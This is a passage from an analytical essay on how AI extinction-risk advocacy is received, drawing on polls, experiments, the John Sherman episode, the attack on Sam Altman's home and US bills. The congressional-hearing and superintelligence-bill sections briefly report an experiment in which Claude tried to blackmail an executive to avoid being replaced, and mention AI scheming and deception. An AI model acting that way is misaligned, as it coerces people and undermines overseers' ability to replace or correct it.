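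The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the message. But the paper also cites news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots as a subject that grips the public, and those stories are about death too. Perhaps people recoil only from reminders of their own death. Even then, the theory doesn't easily explain the response to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that the paper counts as a success. The paper's explanation is that viewers could relate to the film because many remembered the Second World War. That explains why the film felt real, but not why viewers didn't reject its reminder that they might die.

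The second barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate the growth of anything that keeps doubling. Experiments have found it even in highly educated people who know about the bias. It could well make a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic. But it should also make people underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, and the jobs messages did very well.

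The third explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation has the most support, since closeness to home predicted action in the British trial. But people also worry about AI on others' behalf. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that 55% of participants in a Clearer Thinking study were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Their top concerns, out of 16, were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. People can picture all of these without having experienced them, so familiarity may matter more than a personal stake.

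### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that extinction messages work too well. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco companies that fought regulation by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that executives talk up future catastrophes to make present harms seem small and to suggest that only they can control their creations. Nature's editors made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. According to *Big bang, low bar*, they wanted people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

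Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in all:

| Experiment | Participants |
|---|---|
| February | 3,000 Americans |
| May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| June | 4,800 Americans |

One group of participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI's existential risks. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all have the same tone.

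The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

One result weakly suggested that extinction messages distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which the researchers designed partly to check the earlier results, the rating rose by 0.11 points instead. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of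 about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk. It is less useful against Kayser-Bril's argument, which is mainly about politicians. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

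A writer who works in AI governance looked for signs of distraction in the months after the two open letters of 2023. The writer was closer to the existential risk camp than to its critics, but reported evidence on both sides:

- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had herself warned of distraction, called it "quite comprehensive". But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI summit were on subjects related to existential risk.
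- **Searches:** Google searches for prominent critics and their organizations mostly held up or rose. In a simple statistical model, more searches for existential risk went with somewhat fewer for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- **Money:** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.

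This evidence is inconclusive, as the writer acknowledged. Interest in all aspects of AI soared in 2023, so critics of present harms could have gained attention but received a smaller share of it than they would have without the talk of extinction. The data also end in 2023. Still, anyone who thinks extinction talk crowded out other concerns should be able to point to something those concerns lost, and the British summit is the clearest example here.

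Kayser-Bril also points to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence suggests that extinction talk benefits the industry, but lobbying and fear of falling behind economically could also explain her push to weaken the Act. That idea also fits badly with the actions of the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped to fund, which has tried to quash the debate about AI overpowering humanity. Companies may have found the subject useful in 2023 but come to see it as inconvenient since then.

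### Did concern about loss of control collapse?

Advocates who want to lead with other issues sometimes cite a fall in public concern about losing control of AI. The technology founder who thinks advocates shouldn't open with extinction writes that the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that this concern had dropped from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Seismic staff helped write, describes it as holding steady at around 60%, citing a 2023 British government survey and the same Seismic report.

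Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so that survey alone can't show a two-year fall. The 67% must come from an earlier poll, which may have used a different question or covered different countries. The claim that concern held steady also compares separate polls, so it has a similar weakness. Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), gives 60% as the share of people concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and it gives no figure for loss of control.

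These sources don't establish that concern halved or that it held steady. Small changes in wording could explain much of the gap, since "concerned" might mean anything from slightly uneasy to very worried. Measuring a trend reliably would require asking the same question at least twice, of similar samples in the same countries.

### Believing, worrying, ranking and acting

People also cite polls that measure different things as though they all measured support for the extinction message. Some measure whether the idea comes to mind. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". In its latest count, 34% of the American public named AI. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public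 Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which used a similar question, only 9% of British adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The two surveys differ in country and date, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend.

Many more people accept the idea when a pollster suggests it. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. They could agree without giving anything up or judging how likely extinction is.

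People can also believe that AI may cause extinction without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes a survey in which 22% of American adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, though 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. The post argues that at least 22% ought to worry a lot, but fewer than 10% did. The time frame helps explain this gap, since only 9% thought extinction moderately likely within ten years, and people seldom worry much about dangers they expect decades away.

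When Seismic asked people about important problems, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A voter can sincerely agree that AI might kill everyone and still choose a candidate because of rents or hospitals, so this ranking matters more to a politician counting votes than the 70% who agreed with the statement.

Getting people to act is the hardest. Around 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, the largest protest so far that was only about AI's risks. The technology founder contrasts this with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 people signed against a data center and stopped it, but signing a petition is much easier than marching. PauseAI UK says the march was a joint event with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and that the two groups were present in equal numbers. Any evidence the low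 turnout provides against extinction messages therefore applies equally to messages about present harms.

### What the audience thinks of the speaker

An advocate can fail to persuade people, or to get them to act, without seeming odd to them. A listener might find a warning about extinction sensible and the speaker impressive, but do nothing because they doubt that anything they could do would help. Another might consider the argument fairly and reject it. One reader of the technology founder's post thought extinction risk was massively overblown and refused to join a movement devoted solely to it, but would have joined one about visible harms. That reader disagreed about the facts, which needn't make them distrust an advocate's advice on other subjects.

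None of these studies reports what participants thought of the person giving the message. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition, belief in conspiracies and feelings about AI, but not the credibility of the people giving the warnings. The American message test asked people to compare unattributed sentences. The British trial's reported results cover concern, emotions and willingness to act.

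*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to testing how the public responds to extinction messages. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Among the 89 whose answers could be matched, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it.

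People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers would be unlikely to have moved toward Soares's view if they had thought he was a crank. So a blunt advocate can persuade people who are new to the argument, at least in an hour-long conversation with a skeptical interviewer.

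The audience was unusually friendly, though. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group, and Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the paper. The researchers also had to leave out 40 people who answered the first survey but not the second, a group that would include anyone who left because they found Soares too strange.

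## Whether blunt and cautious advocates help or hurt each other

Blunt advocates may make cautious ones seem sensible by comparison, in which case a movement should want some of each. But a lawmaker who finds one advocate strange may instead come to avoid everyone who works on the same cause, and then a blunt speech also hurts advocates who had no part in it.

### The window and the flank

Defenders of blunt talk often appeal to the Overton window, Joseph Overton's idea that politicians mostly choose among policies that already seem acceptable, and that it takes outsiders to change which ones do. On this view, campaigners who demand a worldwide ban on superintelligence make compulsory safety testing sound moderate, even if they never get the ban.

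The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that how radical a group is depends on how far outsiders see its objectives, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. A demand for a ban could therefore seem radical to a trade minister and ordinary to the British MPs who co-signed one.

The Overton window concerns policies and the radical flank effect concerns organizations, so protests can help a policy but hurt an organization that supports it. For example, protesters might make a testing law easier to pass but make officials warier of the think tank that drafted it.

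### Radical tactics and radical aims

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the flank effect on 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In the climate experiment, 1,656 people first read about a group called Climate Action Today. The researchers independently varied the group's aims and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

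Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully. People liked it better if the first group had used radical tactics:

| View of the moderate group (100-point scales) | First group was peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
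| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act on its behalf | 48.9 | 53.1 |

These effects are small. Reading about the stone-throwers raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, if we randomly chose one person who had read about them and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderate group more about 54% of the time. The gain in the animal rights experiment was about the same relative size.

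In the climate experiment, whether the first group's aims were radical made no significant difference to any view of the moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was about 71 either way, and with a sample this large, a true difference of more than about three points is unlikely. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims slightly increased identification with the moderates but not support for them. Support for the radical group itself was about one point lower on a seven-point scale when its tactics were radical, and almost two points lower when its aims were.

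Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored the moderates. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison, whereas someone who hears about them months apart may not tell them apart. No one in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the two groups were really one, as a movement's opponents often do.

Other studies mostly agree that radicals can help moderates, though not reliably. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had participants read fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment (485 people), but only reduced support for the radicals in the American one (455 people). In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after suggested that greater awareness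 of the group went with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization. But radicals can also hurt the cause as a whole. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movements behind them.

Most blunt AI safety advocates have radical aims but use conventional tactics. ControlAI briefs lawmakers, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. The experiments therefore suggest that their demand for a ban does little to help or harm more moderate groups. This counts against both the cautious advocates' fear of being discredited by association and the blunt advocates' claim that they make everyone else look reasonable.

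It doesn't refute the Overton argument, because reading one paragraph about a radical demand is very different from hearing that demand for years. Simpson and colleagues also didn't vary rhetoric separately, so their results don't show what happens when one group says that everyone will die and another talks about incident reports.

### Quiet groups and loud ones

Some advocates want blunt and cautious groups to divide the work, with protesters making the issue harder for politicians to ignore and quieter groups giving officials proposals they can pass. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from this variety. Some groups made the idea of a "climate emergency" mainstream, while others elected green candidates or bought shares in energy companies to press for change from within.

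Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to the issue, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. We can't know how those groups would have done without the roadblocks, and energy prices also gave politicians a reason to care about insulation.

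Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes encouragement from the British abolitionists, who combined lobbying with growing popular support. They took 20 years to end the slave trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery, which is far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

Rogers thinks the climate movement's variety works because its groups agree on the overall goal of limiting warming. People who worry about AI don't share an overall goal. Artists want to protect their copyrights, towns want to stop data centers, and some safety researchers work at the companies that PauseAI wants to halt. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US complains that advocates still treat some AI companies as "good guys".

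Cautious groups also have to confirm what the blunt campaigners say, or they risk making them look like cranks, as the commenter on CeSIA's website feared. Cautious groups can keep their sober tone and smaller requests, but the arrangement fails if they hide that they share the campaigners' worry.

### Leicht's objection to a movement

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates as long as audiences see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts that audiences would see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors often support both. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The names also cause confusion, since PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organizations. One reader told PauseAI that only a new name, not a disclaimer, would stop people from judging them together.

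Leicht mainly fears that protests will hurt the experts. Few people outside the field know its arguments well, so he expects a televised protest to shape their idea of AI safety more than years of careful research. Opponents can then blame the whole field for the protesters' worst moments. He points out that Sam Bankman-Fried's fall badly damaged the field, though he thinks it attracted less coverage than visible protests tend to get.

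Leicht also expects a mass movement to lose its focus on extinction. The policies that would reduce the danger change with the technology. For example, the 2023 letter asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4, which would be unworkable now. But people who have marched for one demand may see a new one as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count the deaths, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht predicts that more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, would gradually take over.

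Recruitment at PauseAI Australia gives this prediction some support. A founding director estimates that about half of its recruits are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The group tries to steer its conversations with politicians back to extinction, which may work while it is small. ControlAI was able to change its demand from binding regulation in 2025 to a ban in 2026, but it is a professional campaign group with no mass membership to persuade.

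Critics of PauseAI have described a worse kind of capture, in which AI companies could set up a body to regulate themselves, get it a role in enforcing a treaty, and win an exception for "safety research" that lets them continue while everyone else stops. The same could happen to a law that insiders negotiated, so this risk is a reason to draft carefully rather than to avoid protest.

Finally, Leicht worries that organizing would make genuine public feeling look manufactured. He says 99 senators voted against the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because they believed the opposition was grassroots. In his view, politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of wider public feeling, and would stop seeing them that way if donors had organized them.

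Critics later accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruist donors, as Leicht would have predicted. But more than a year after he wrote, politicians still took public anger about AI seriously enough that candidates in the 2026 midterms paid for advertisements appealing to it.

### McCoy's reply

Alex McCoy of Humans First considers Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will inevitably legislate on AI and that organized groups will shape what it passes. He argued that AI safety advocates will never overcome the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so they need allies with power of their own. He thinks these allies will mobilize over concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which he calls "symptoms" of the same underlying problem that extinction advocates have noticed from another angle.

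Others add that insiders are less trusted than they think. The researcher Richard Ngo has said that outsiders struggle to believe the field's stated motives when its actions so often look like a deliberate pursuit of power. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges at least part of the movement to talk with people as equals at town halls, unions and churches.

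McCoy has a good point about durability. Insiders helped win President Biden's executive order, and President Trump rescinded it without offending any large group of voters. But McCoy hasn't shown that his allies would defend a law about loss of control over AI. A union could stop campaigning once it had won protection for its members' jobs.

The two men disagree less than they appear to. Leicht also wants groups that represent particular constituencies, and his model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He objects to presenting them all as AI safety groups, because one group's mistakes would then damage the rest. He also concedes to Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution to it.

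### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a respected organization, hired John Sherman, a blunt communicator who was an award-winning journalist and podcast host. It wanted him to make AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation", according to its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. They parted ways a little over two weeks later.

According to Transformer, the break came after people found podcast clips in which Sherman said the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who learned their lives were at risk would reasonably want to shut the work down.

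The problem was an image of arson. It can't have been talk of extinction, because this organization had published the 22-word extinction statement. A commenter on the forum post *dirk's quick takes* argued that speakers have to consider what the most extreme listener might feel encouraged to do, as well as what they literally said. That seems right, and advocates can follow the advice without softening their account of the danger.

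The center evidently expected Sherman's words to damage it, but Transformer's account mentions no policymaker who complained or cut off contact. The center also kept trying to reach the public, and in June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, as its head of public engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an exterior gate but injured nobody, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They allege he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

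According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found the man with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say the document advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. According to the federal complaint, he also wrote about "our impending extinction". Transformer reports that he had published Substack posts about existential risk earlier in the year.

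He faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. In July his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

His known links to advocacy groups are slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack and said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI, a more confrontational group, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about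 violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. The head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work David Sacks had cited, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said people too easily confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He thought ignoring people's concerns can itself push a few toward extremes.

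PauseAI similarly argues that peaceful movements give frightened people something constructive to do. This case is weak support for that argument, because the suspect had found two such movements and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. But it also doesn't show that extinction talk caused the attack, particularly if he was psychotic.

The attack followed a scare in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI had alerted security at the major AI companies, according to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had earlier expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law as civil disobedience. So even PauseAI, which cautious insiders regard as the radical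 flank, has tried to keep its distance from a more radical group.

### Did policymakers think less of moderate groups?

There is no good evidence that Sherman's remarks or the attack changed how policymakers saw moderate groups. The best documented harm was to PauseAI US. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she faced questions about it when she landed. She felt that people were smearing her group by association. Goldman's article doesn't report that any congressional office canceled a meeting, but it came out only five days after the attack, and offices seldom disclose whom they have declined to meet.

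The officials quoted in the Justice Department's announcement condemned the violence and said they might treat it as domestic terrorism. They didn't blame any AI safety organization.

Policy did not turn against the advocates after the attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* describes a White House shift away from its hands-off position on frontier AI, a change the New York Times attributed to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to accelerate cyberattacks. In September, more than 70 British parliamentarians asked for a ban on superintelligence. Neither would be likely if the attack had made the whole subject disreputable, but news about AI's abilities could easily have hidden a smaller loss of trust.

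Advocacy groups could look for such a loss in their own records by counting how many offices agreed to meet them in the weeks before and after 10 April, then comparing PauseAI's figures with those of groups that don't protest. If only PauseAI's figures fell, policymakers were telling the groups apart, but if every group's fell, Leicht was right about guilt by association.

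## How politicians' own language about AI changed from 2023 to 2026

Advocacy groups have not published such figures, but politicians' words are on the public record. If talk of extinction makes a speaker look odd, elected politicians have good reason to avoid it, since opponents search their speeches for embarrassing remarks and voters can remove them from office. Between 2023 and 2026, a few leading politicians began to warn of extinction, governments moved away from the subject, and a growing number of legislators then returned to it.

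### Laughter and a closed room

At the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" from Yudkowsky's article, which Time had published the day before. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and people in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery and said the administration had a process for dealing with AI's risks.

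This is probably the best-known case of people in an official setting laughing at the idea. But Doocy asked the question deadpan and often sparred with Jean-Pierre, so it is hard to tell how much of the laughter was about extinction.

Less than six months later, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament, and she remained president of the European Commission. Like ControlAI's staff, she relied on the authority of the people who had signed it.

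In December 2023 the US Senate held a forum on AI risk with "doomsday scenarios" in its title. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, submitted a written statement, *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Bourgon, 2023). He told the senators that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving the problem of aligning it, but that present systems posed no such threat. He proposed an international coalition to prevent smarter-than-human AI, along with fairly ordinary measures such as compulsory testing and a registry of advanced chips.

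Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, gave the senators the opposite advice. In her briefing for the same forum (Omaar, 2023), she argued that "apocalyptic religious language" about existential risk only prevents good-faith efforts to deal with it. Her main example was "God-like AI", a phrase from an article by the investor Ian Hogarth. She compared the fear of such AI to the worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

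Bourgon's invitation is some evidence that blunt language didn't exclude people from policy discussions, since MIRI was well known for predicting extinction. Omaar gave no example of a policymaker whom such language had put off. She also objected to religious metaphors, which Bourgon didn't use, and agreed that policymakers would have to contend with the risk because they couldn't know which experts were right. Hogarth's phrase doesn't seem to have hurt him either, since the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce two months after his article.

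The written statements are public, but we don't know what the senators thought of either witness. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Chuck Schumer held these forums behind closed doors.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models. The committee thought fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It judged that existential risks would almost certainly not materialize within three years, and were highly likely not to within a decade. It wanted the government to pay more attention to AI's opportunities.

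The committee had considered the danger and rejected it, at least for the near future. Its report shows that the peers disagreed about the facts, but not that they thought less of the people who had warned them. The House of Lords remained open to the subject and held its two debates on superintelligence and extinction less than two years later.

In 2025 two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Peter Kyle announced the change at the same Munich conference where he warned about losing control of AI, so the government was evidently still worried about that risk. It said the institute would focus on serious security risks and would not work on bias or free speech.

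The United States went further in June, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Trump administration seems to have associated "safety" with content moderation and red tape more than with extinction. The renamings show that a milder term can become a liability too, since an advocate who had switched from "extinction risk" to "AI safety" to sound respectable would have had to switch again.

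### A hearing about China

Three weeks after the American renaming, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed losing control of AI at some length, although its hearing was about competition with China (*Algorithms and Authoritarians* transcript, 2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army". He called this a nightmare scenario that should wake Congress up, and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. A year earlier, Jay Obernolte had said that AI's dangers did not include an army of evil robots.

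Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI and leave the whole world to deal with it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was disturbed by an Anthropic experiment in which its Claude model tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Jack Clark of Anthropic told him not to worry, because companies were doing this research and publishing it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that would soon conduct their own research and might solve problems in ways people couldn't control.

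In *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Transformer's writer thought Washington's awareness of AGI would have been unthinkable months earlier. The writer recalled a similar moment in spring 2023 but expected this one to last, though he or she admitted this might be wishful thinking. TheZvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford calling one discussion the most "AGI-serious" in the history of Congress. Eleven years earlier, in his post on weirdness points, Wildeford had advised effective altruists to leave the subject to MIRI.

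The transcript also supports a more cautious reading. Only four of the 14 members who spoke raised the possibility of AI acting outside human control, and the word "extinction" does not appear. Tokuda introduced her question as "something that is a bit existential, if you will", which suggests that she still felt somewhat apologetic about raising it. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", but concluded that America had to win the race and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project because, in his view, whichever country reached superintelligence first would set the rules.

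One member, Iowa Republican Ashley Hinson, asked about the network of donors and advocates behind AI safety. She noted that people at Anthropic had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked Clark how the company managed conflicts of interest. He said Anthropic's aim was to win the race with reliable technology, and she moved on to China's DeepSeek. Even so, the other members kept asking Clark for advice.

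### From questions to bills

Over the next 15 months, members of Congress put forward at least four bills that address loss of control or a threat to humanity:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | How it describes the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Evaluation of the most advanced systems before release | Loss of control and scheming by AI |
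| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new or upgraded AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law | "Existential risks", along with harm to workers, privacy and the environment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | "Catastrophic harm" |
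| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

None of the bills has become law. The two with a Republican sponsor describe narrower dangers and would require less, while the two that refer to humanity's future have sponsors on the left. The bluntest bills would also require the most, so their wording may have little to do with who sponsors them, and the pattern may not support cautious advocates' case for milder language.

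Some Republicans have been blunt as well. Segerie points out in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that Hawley proposed his bill while his own party's administration was taking the opposite approach. In April 2026 Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly*. Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, answered that he didn't think AI was going to kill us.

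Both sponsors of the kill switch bill had already shown an interest in the danger. Lieu signed the 22-word extinction statement in 2023, and Moran asked about self-improving AI at the China hearing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the requirement as a duty on developers to keep control of what they build. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could also order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

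Lieu's career offers limited evidence on whether extinction talk damages a politician. He has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", and in November 2026 he was about to move up from vice chair to chair of the House Democratic caucus. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he wants Congress to pass his AI kill switch bill between the election and January. His colleagues evidently didn't hold the 2023 statement against him for long, if they ever did. But he has a computer science degree and years of standing with them, so his experience may not reassure a young policy fellow.

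### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligent AI, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the text on 23 September. The proposal would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

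Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

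Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, credited the sponsors with "taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In this case an elected senator was asking for more than an advocacy group would support, the reverse of the usual worry that advocates will seem extreme to politicians.

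In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that the bill is too broad because AI already in use has the traits it would forbid. The objection is serious, and a critic can make it without finding the bill's sponsors strange. The official summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans, and Claude's attempted blackmail shows how early a model can display something like that.

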